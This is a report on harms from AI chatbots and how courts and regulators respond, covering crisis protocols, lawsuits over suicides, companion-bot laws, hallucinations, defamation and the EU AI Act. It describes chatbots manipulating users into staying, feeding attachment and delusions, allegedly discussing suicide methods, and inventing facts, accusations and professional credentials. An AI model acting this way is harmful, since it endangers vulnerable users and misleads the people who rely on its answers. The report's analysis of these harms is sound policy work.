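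A memory function can carry a false belief or a romantic attachment into the next day's conversation. Companies that earn money from time spent in an app also have a reason to prolong conversations. Julian De Freitas and colleagues looked at 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps in 2025 and found that more than a third of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In their experiments, such replies kept people talking, mostly out of curiosity or anger.

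Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. Long conversations would be risky even if the safeguards did not weaken. If a chatbot handles 99 percent of dangerous messages well, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer in 100 such messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

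Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The logs illustrate how such harm can develop, but they cannot show how common it is, because the researchers chose people who already reported harm.

### How many users show signs of crisis

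The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated what share of weekly users showed signs of three kinds of trouble, and tested whether a new version of its GPT-5 model answered such users better. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the percentages into numbers of people by multiplying them by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, and the third can be converted the same way.

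| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Acceptable answers in hard test cases, old and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% |

One person can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. OpenAI warns that the signs are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. No one outside OpenAI has the conversations needed to repeat the count.

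The figures also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. In the US government's 2023 survey, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. Comparing the two can't show whether ChatGPT's users are worse off than other people, because one is a yearly survey and the other is a weekly software estimate.

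The last column of the table measures whether answers followed OpenAI's own guidelines. OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, and they found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model. But the experts agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A score of 91 percent therefore depends partly on a standard that clinicians dispute, and it does not measure what happened to users.

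### Cause, correlation and benefit

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI tested ordinary chatbot use in a four-week trial in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of topics. The participants who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

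Roy Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression than people who did not use it. The survey took place at one point in time, so it too can't show whether AI use contributed to depression, depression led to AI use, or something else, such as unemployment, led to both.

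Clinical records give a closer view of severe cases. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. In 2026 they reported a few dozen patients who seemed to have been harmed by using chatbots, most often because their delusions got worse. The search probably missed cases, since doctors rarely ask about chatbots. But a doctor's note that a chatbot worsened a delusion is a judgement about one patient, and the doctor cannot know how the illness would have developed without the chatbot.

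Experiments have also found benefits. In another study by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by 51 percent on average among its users, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. Research staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, a level of supervision that no general chatbot offers. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

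Chatbots probably worsen some people's crises. The experiments on sycophancy show a plausible cause, and the clinical records describe patients whose crises are consistent with it. Nobody knows how often chatbots cause this harm, or whether they prevent more suicides than they contribute to. This uncertainty is a better argument for requiring chatbots to respond competently to people in danger than for keeping adults away from chatbots altogether.

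### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to help him write a note. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents argue that the company blocks users who ask for copyrighted material and could have blocked these conversations too.

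The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, under which the parents would have to prove that ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings, but not that OpenAI was careless. Two negligence claims cover the same faults in case the court rejects strict liability. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death and a "survival action", which lets a dead person's estate bring the claims the person could have brought.

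OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help and had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years. The referrals are weaker evidence for OpenAI than they may seem, because they suggest that its software repeatedly detected the danger and they don't rule out a few very harmful answers in between. The earlier suicidal thoughts are a stronger point because they bear on causation.

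OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act, ThePrint reports.

### From one suit to thirty-three

In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Raine. Under coordination, one judge handles the questions the suits share, but each family keeps its own case. The number of suits had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

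That Lebanese case shows how hard some dangerous conversations are to detect. Charbel Habib says that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). A filter for mentions of self-harm would not flag either word.

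Other suits are about delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate claims that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, and her estate has brought a separate suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state cases would not resolve all of the estate's claims, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His decision does not establish that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

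Strict liability applies only if ChatGPT is a "product". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by a Minnesota law journal, points out that courts have usually treated software as a service. If the California court does the same, the families can still sue for negligence, but they would have to show what a careful company would have done differently.

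### Character.AI and the free speech defence

A federal court in Florida has given an early answer in a case against Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become attached to one of its characters and that the service lacked adequate protections for a child who spoke of killing himself. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to build the service.

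Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot is a service whose words the First Amendment protects as speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as weak age checks, but not for complaints about ideas the characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

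The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstates the ruling by reading it to mean that the output is not protected speech because no human intended to express anything by it. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the case may continue. Conway could have reached a different view after seeing evidence of how people at Character.AI shaped the characters' answers.

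The judge never had to decide, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement means no appeals court will review this one. In November 2025, Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

The speech question also affects the new state laws. American courts usually accept a duty to disclose a plain fact, such as "this is a machine", more readily than a ban on saying certain things. If a higher court held that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, rules against emotionally manipulative replies would be harder to defend than rules requiring notices or hotline numbers.

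### What the twelve state laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the provider must say that it isn't one. The provider must also keep a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer people at risk to a crisis service and publish details of the protocol on its website. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

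The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September, and *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

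| Subject | What the laws share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI | Some require it once, others repeatedly; Washington's providers must stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user |
| Minors | Ten require extra protection, generally against sexual content, manipulation and dependence | New York and Rhode Island have no such rules; Colorado and Georgia require providers to estimate age, Georgia only in proportion to the risk of sexual content |
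| Crisis protocol | All twelve require detection of suicidal or self-harm statements and referral to help | Several add eating disorders, violence or severe emotional crises; Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation |
| Professional claims | Several forbid a chatbot to pose as a mental health professional | Colorado adds other professions, including dietitians and lawyers |

The laws also cover different products. Most are limited to chatbots with human-like features that keep up a relationship. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska more broadly cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, so they are more likely to apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. All the laws except Hawaii's have an exemption for chatbots used for business purposes, which would normally cover the shoe shop's support chat.

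Most of the laws require a provider to take reasonable measures against particular harms when it knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. Connecticut instead forbids offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of harmful interactions listed in its law.

Oregon's law goes furthest on what happens after the first referral. If a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number, the provider must have the chatbot give "additional intervention", according to Tobey and colleagues. The provider must use clinical best practices and expertise to choose the intervention. It could, for example, end a role-play, have the chatbot ask directly about immediate danger, or offer to connect the user with a counsellor. A provider that only displayed the same number again would find it hard to call that an additional intervention.

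By comparison, the EU's AI Act does not specifically require a crisis protocol. Its transparency duty and its ban on harmful manipulation address some of these dangers, and general consumer and product safety law has to cover the rest.

### A crisis protocol in operation

Suppose a woman who has talked to a companion chatbot for months writes that her family would be better off without her. A separate program usually checks messages for signs of risk. Her message doesn't mention suicide, so the program has to detect an indirect sign, perhaps by analyzing earlier messages too.

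Detection of this kind always involves a trade-off. Take a million weekly users, of whom 0.15 percent, or 1,500, show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A program that catches 90 percent of them finds 1,350. If it also wrongly flags just 1 percent of everyone else, it produces almost 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight is right. The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs before the program flags someone, but the program will then miss more people in danger. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a kinder answer and a phone number, but much more if it leads to a call to the police.

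Once the program flags the message, the tool has to respond. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began passing conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently. A good answer would take the woman's statement seriously, ask what she means and avoid agreeing that her family would be better off. OpenAI says it also trains its models to encourage contact with other people and not to confirm delusions.

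The chatbot then refers her to a crisis service in her own country, such as the 988 line in the United States. This referral is the core of the duty under SB 243, and a provider can meet it with an on-screen message. If she says she won't call and keeps returning to the subject, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require the provider's protocol to escalate.

A chatbot can escalate by involving someone outside the conversation. OpenAI announced in 2025 that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, and that parents who linked their account to a teenager's could receive an alert. An alert can bring help within minutes, but it can also reveal something a teenager has good reason to hide from a violent or hostile parent. If people expect the chatbot to report them, some will stop telling it how they feel.

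Finally, from July 2027, SB 243 requires providers to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that includes the number of crisis referrals but no personal details. The state will learn how often chatbots displayed a referral, but not how often users called the crisis line or how many people in crisis the software missed.

### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and impose more duties than any of the American laws. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless these provide such interaction.

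Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like service. They must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls. Adults get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Providers also may not flatter users so much that they become dependent, or prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found this last tactic on companion apps.

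The crisis duty applies to users of any age. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-like Interaction Services* (translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, 2026) require a provider that notices extreme emotion to have the chatbot calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If a user shows clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must ask for the contact's details at sign-up. The same duty applies when a user suffers a major financial loss, which could cover someone being scammed.

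The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025) would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Regulators dropped that requirement from the final rules, which require the provider to give help and contact someone. Under the draft, a large service would have needed trained staff at all hours, and a large number of them because detection produces many false alarms.

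American laws mostly give users information and leave the next step to them. *Embedded Values and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws and attributes the difference to how each country views the user. In Xin's account, American lawmakers let people choose their own relationships with chatbots and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties to other people. The contrast has since weakened, because many of the newer state laws also restrict emotional manipulation, at least of minors.

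Chinese experts have criticized the rules for vagueness. In *Changes in Human-like Interaction Services* (Feng, 2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says nobody has defined in measurable terms when a chatbot induces addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-like Interaction Services*, object that the rules identify vulnerable people only by age, and argue that mental health should count too. A depressed 30-year-old can be in more danger than a contented 70-year-old, but a provider would need sensitive health data to know which user is depressed.

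Some large companies withdrew features instead of working out what the rules allowed. Doubao and Qwen, two leading Chinese chatbots, closed their user-made characters on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had removed a similar function from Yuanbao two weeks earlier. In an interview for *New Rules on Human-like AI Take Effect* (Song and Wen, 2026), the law professor Xue Jun blamed compliance costs and legal uncertainty. Users complained online that they were heartbroken to lose characters they had talked to for a long time. Doubao deletes the data after three months.

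The fines alone would hardly have deterred these companies. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. But authorities can order a provider to shut the service down, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

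## What must happen when a tool gives false information or poses as a professional?

A chatbot can also harm people who are not in crisis if it gives them a false answer and they act on it. No general law in the EU or the United States requires a model's answers to be true, so courts and regulators apply older rules on careless statements, defamation, personal data and advertising. They disagree about how far a company can protect itself by warning people that its tool makes mistakes.

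### Why models state falsehoods fluently

A model learns grammar from patterns that recur millions of times in its training text, but many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expect a newly trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of those in its training text appear only once. The wrong dates will look just like the right ones. Researchers call such confident errors hallucinations.

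Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want the tests to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 90 percent likely to be right. Human raters add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

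A comparison OpenAI published in 2025 shows that a model can make far fewer errors if it declines to answer when unsure. On a test of obscure facts, the older o4-mini model answered almost every question and got 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half the questions and got 26 percent wrong, while its share of correct answers was almost the same (22 percent against 24). Giving a model search results also helps, although the search may return the wrong document or the model may misread what it finds.

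Errors are unlikely to disappear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can be right on every input. The proof doesn't show how often a model must be wrong, and a tool can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. The same paper cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their uncertainty, so developers still have room to reduce errors.

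### How often tools are wrong

The largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to their toolkit, journalists from 22 broadcasters judged the answers of four assistants. In law, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested commercial research tools that search legal databases before answering. In medicine, Rachel Draelos and colleagues (2025) had physicians judge chatbots' answers to patients' questions, and David Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on real cases that family doctors had referred to specialists.

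| Study | What it tested | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | More than 3,000 news answers, June–July 2025 | Anything that could materially mislead the user | 45% |
| Magesh and colleagues | More than 200 legal questions | A false statement, or a citation that does not support the claim | 17% to 33%, depending on the tool |
| Draelos and colleagues | 888 answers to 222 patient questions | Advice that physicians judged unsafe | 5% to 13%, depending on the chatbot |
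| Wu and colleagues | 31 models on 100 medical cases | Advice, or missing advice, that could cause severe harm | Up to 22% of cases for the worst model |

The percentages are not comparable because the studies counted different things. The news figure includes poor sourcing, which affected about a third of the answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that only a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content 45%* reports that Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. In the study by Wu and colleagues, about three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as a test the model should have recommended, which a check for false statements would miss.

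Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the rates for current tools are probably lower. People also make mistakes. In 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave four AI products and a group of lawyers 200 legal research questions. The products scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The best models in the study by Wu and colleagues gave safer advice than general physicians. But good answers don't always lead to good decisions. In one trial, people who used models to assess their own symptoms did no better than those who didn't.

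### When a company's own chatbot misinforms a customer

In the best-known case on a chatbot's promises, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite policy, and the airline refused a refund.

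In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had given a customer false information. The adjudicator rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, reasoning that a company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and that a customer has no reason to trust one part of its website less than another.

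The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is well known, but its value as precedent is limited. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada never explained what kind of program its chatbot was. Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so it may not have used a language model. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to produce them, which leaves open whether better-drafted terms could have protected the airline.

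In a German case from May 2026, a cosmetic clinic's chatbot falsely told a user that the clinic's two managing doctors, known as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked for their exact title, it gave one that doesn't exist. The clinic argued that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web pages and answers to common questions, none of which contained the error.

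The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the chatbot was a technical means the clinic used to talk to customers, and its answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. The judges added that the clinic should have foreseen the question, because people considering cosmetic surgery care about a doctor's qualifications. After the complaint, the clinic had easily fixed the problem with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", both of which it could have added before launch.

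The clinic also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would probably not have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. They did not decide whether a company is liable if a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, and allowed a further appeal.

According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the two rulings suggest that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. Pointing to the correct policy on another page is therefore a poor defence for the shoe shop whose chat promises 60 days for returns.

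### Invented accusations

The people most harmed by a false answer may never have used the tool. OpenAI clearly won the first such US defamation case to reach a ruling on the evidence. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

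A Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim in May 2025 on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2025) sets them out: Riehl had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the answer; Walters had not shown what a careful publisher would have done differently; and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. The court rejected his argument that releasing a tool known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was.

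AEI (2025), an American think tank, supports the Walters decision because the ruling encourages companies to warn users and work on reducing errors. But Eric Goldman's blog points out that the court judged OpenAI's care against an industry standard that OpenAI largely sets, and that if warnings were always enough, nobody could win such a case. The facts in Walters were unusually weak, so a case brought by someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false claim would be a better test.

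In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck says that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely linked him to sexual assaults and a white supremacist. He also claims that Google deliberately built in a bias against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. The judge would not rule this out before seeing evidence. The chatbot's statement is poor evidence, though, because a model generates descriptions of its own programming in the same way as any other text.

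German courts have been more willing to hold the provider responsible. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, answered "yes" to a search that combined a publisher's name with the German word for "scam". They linked the publisher to firms it had no connection to. Their sources included a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

The Munich court issued an interim injunction in May. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), held that the overview was Google's own statement, since no linked page made the same claims. Google argued that users could check the links, but the judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can defame someone even if the article corrects it. They also denied Google the protection that German law gives ordinary search engines, because people can use the internet without AI summaries.

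Google has announced an appeal and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes from this ruling and three other German decisions that any company placing a generative tool between itself and the public is now responsible for the tool's output. One of the three, a Hamburg case also described in OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), concerned Grok's false claim that an association had received government funding. Vetrugno's conclusion is a little too broad, because the Munich judges in the Google case left open whether Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint. They did not need to decide, since the publisher had complained twice.

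The American and German results also differ because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. The publisher asked the court to stop a false statement, for which German law doesn't require proof of fault. Walters sought damages and had to show at least negligence. An injunction costs a company little if it can correct the error, but it doesn't compensate a business for customers it has already lost.

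### Accuracy under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb used this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

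Such an error is harder to correct than one in a database because the model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. OpenAI can filter answers that contain his name, but the filter would also block true statements about him and about other people with the same name. It can also have ChatGPT search the web before answering. noyb said this had stopped ChatGPT from repeating the story, but objected that the false information might remain inside the model.

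In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities said that warning users about possible errors was useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. That view is hard to reconcile with the Georgia ruling, where warnings counted strongly in OpenAI's favour. It remains unclear what "every reasonable step" means for generated text. The rule also protects only living individuals, so it would not have helped the Munich publisher or a customer who received the wrong returns policy.

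### Lawyers who file invented cases

The law usually makes professionals check the results of the tools they use. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Penalties have risen since. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were false. He had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it and filed the result without reading it. The court refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the false quotations either. In Alabama, a federal judge reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from a case and ordered them to show the reprimand to their clients.

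These sanctions have not ended the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected more than a thousand legal decisions worldwide that deal with invented material, many involving people who represented themselves. Lawyers can look up a case in minutes, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction has no comparable way to check the answer.

### Tools that claim a profession

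The Federal Trade Commission acts against companies that exaggerate what their tools can do. It said DoNotPay had not tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer. The Commission's 2025 order required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. In another 2025 case, Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but independent testing found it was 53 percent accurate.

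The Commission has become more cautious about acting against tools that merely make deception easier. In December 2025, it cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

The DoNotPay and Workado orders restrict advertising, while state laws on professional titles restrict what the chatbot itself says. Tobey and colleagues report that at least eight states (Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont) have laws on mental health chatbots, separate from the rules in some companion chatbot laws. Since January 2026, California has forbidden AI tools to use titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

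A ban on chatbots claiming professional titles is easy to enforce, since a screenshot of one calling itself a psychologist proves the violation. But a chatbot can give the same advice without the title, so Illinois regulates therapy itself. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

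Illinois's law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A provider must therefore decide when a supportive conversation becomes treatment, and even therapists might disagree about where that happens. The law could also keep out useful tools. Therabot, which reduced depressive symptoms in a supervised trial, could not offer therapy on its own in Illinois.

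### When a health chatbot becomes a medical device

Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from labels, advertising and other evidence. Two tools built on the same model can therefore have different legal status.

| Tool | Likely status |
|---|---|
| App that offers breathing exercises for everyday stress | Not a device, because it only promotes general wellness |
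| App that its maker sells as a treatment for depression | Device |
| Tool that suggests treatments to doctors and shows its reasons | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis of each suggestion and the tool meets other conditions |
| Tool that looks for tumours in scans | Device |

The exemption for the doctors' tool does not cover software that gives the same recommendations to patients. Device makers usually need FDA permission before sale, and they must provide clinical evidence for a new kind of treatment. By November 2025, the agency had not authorised any device that used generative AI to treat mental illness.

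Companies that make general chatbots mostly avoid these rules by saying their products are not for medical purposes. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A small company that claims to treat one illness may therefore face stricter rules than a large one whose chatbot answers questions about all illnesses.

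However, a disclaimer may not protect a provider in court. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's false medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is meant to keep people from mistaking machines for humans or AI-generated content for authentic material. The law firm Lewis Silkin sets out the dates.

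| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form software can read | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for tools on the market before August |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

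A deepfake is a generated or altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a work is evidently artistic or satirical, the deployer can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The disclosure duty for public-interest text doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

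Text is difficult to mark in a machine-readable way because, unlike an image file, which can carry information about its origin, text loses such information when it is copied. One alternative is a watermark in the choice of words. Before choosing each word, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and slightly favours one. In ordinary text, about 100 of 200 words would come from the favoured half. If 140 do, that is more than five standard deviations above the number expected by chance, and a detector with the key can identify the text as generated.

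Watermarking works poorly for short answers, and rewriting the text can remove the watermark. If the shop's chat answers "30 days", it has almost no choice of words in which to hide a mark. The Act requires marking to be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, and it exempts tools that only help with standard editing. A correct mark also does not show whether the content is true, so the Hamm clinic could have labelled its chatbot correctly and still misled its patients.

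### What a reasonable accuracy duty could require

A legal duty never to make mistakes would be unworkable for a tool that answers open questions. A support chatbot that is right 99.9 percent of the time still gives 100 false answers in every 100,000. If each one broke the law, the provider could comply only by refusing most questions or closing the service, and users would lose many good answers. A company can still pay for particular errors, as Air Canada did, because the money it saves by using a chatbot can cover an occasional refund.

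A more realistic duty would start with tests in the setting where people will use the tool. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want the model's developer to test its general behaviour and the company that adapts it to test the result in its own field. The clinic in Hamm would have had to ask its chatbot about the doctors' qualifications, and the shoe shop would have to ask about returns in dozens of wordings. The number of tests should rise with the possible harm, so a tool that discusses drug doses needs far more than one that recommends shoes.

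The duty could also require sources for factual claims, provided somebody checks whether the sources support them. Both the Munich overview and the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had links. Checking a citation against its source is easier to automate than checking whether a statement is true, and the Munich judges thought Google could have checked the overview this way.

Warnings work best when they are specific. A customer who reads that the chat cannot confirm refunds knows to ask a member of staff, but a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help them work out which answers to doubt. A provider can also make the tool decline questions it regularly gets wrong, which protects people who never read warnings.

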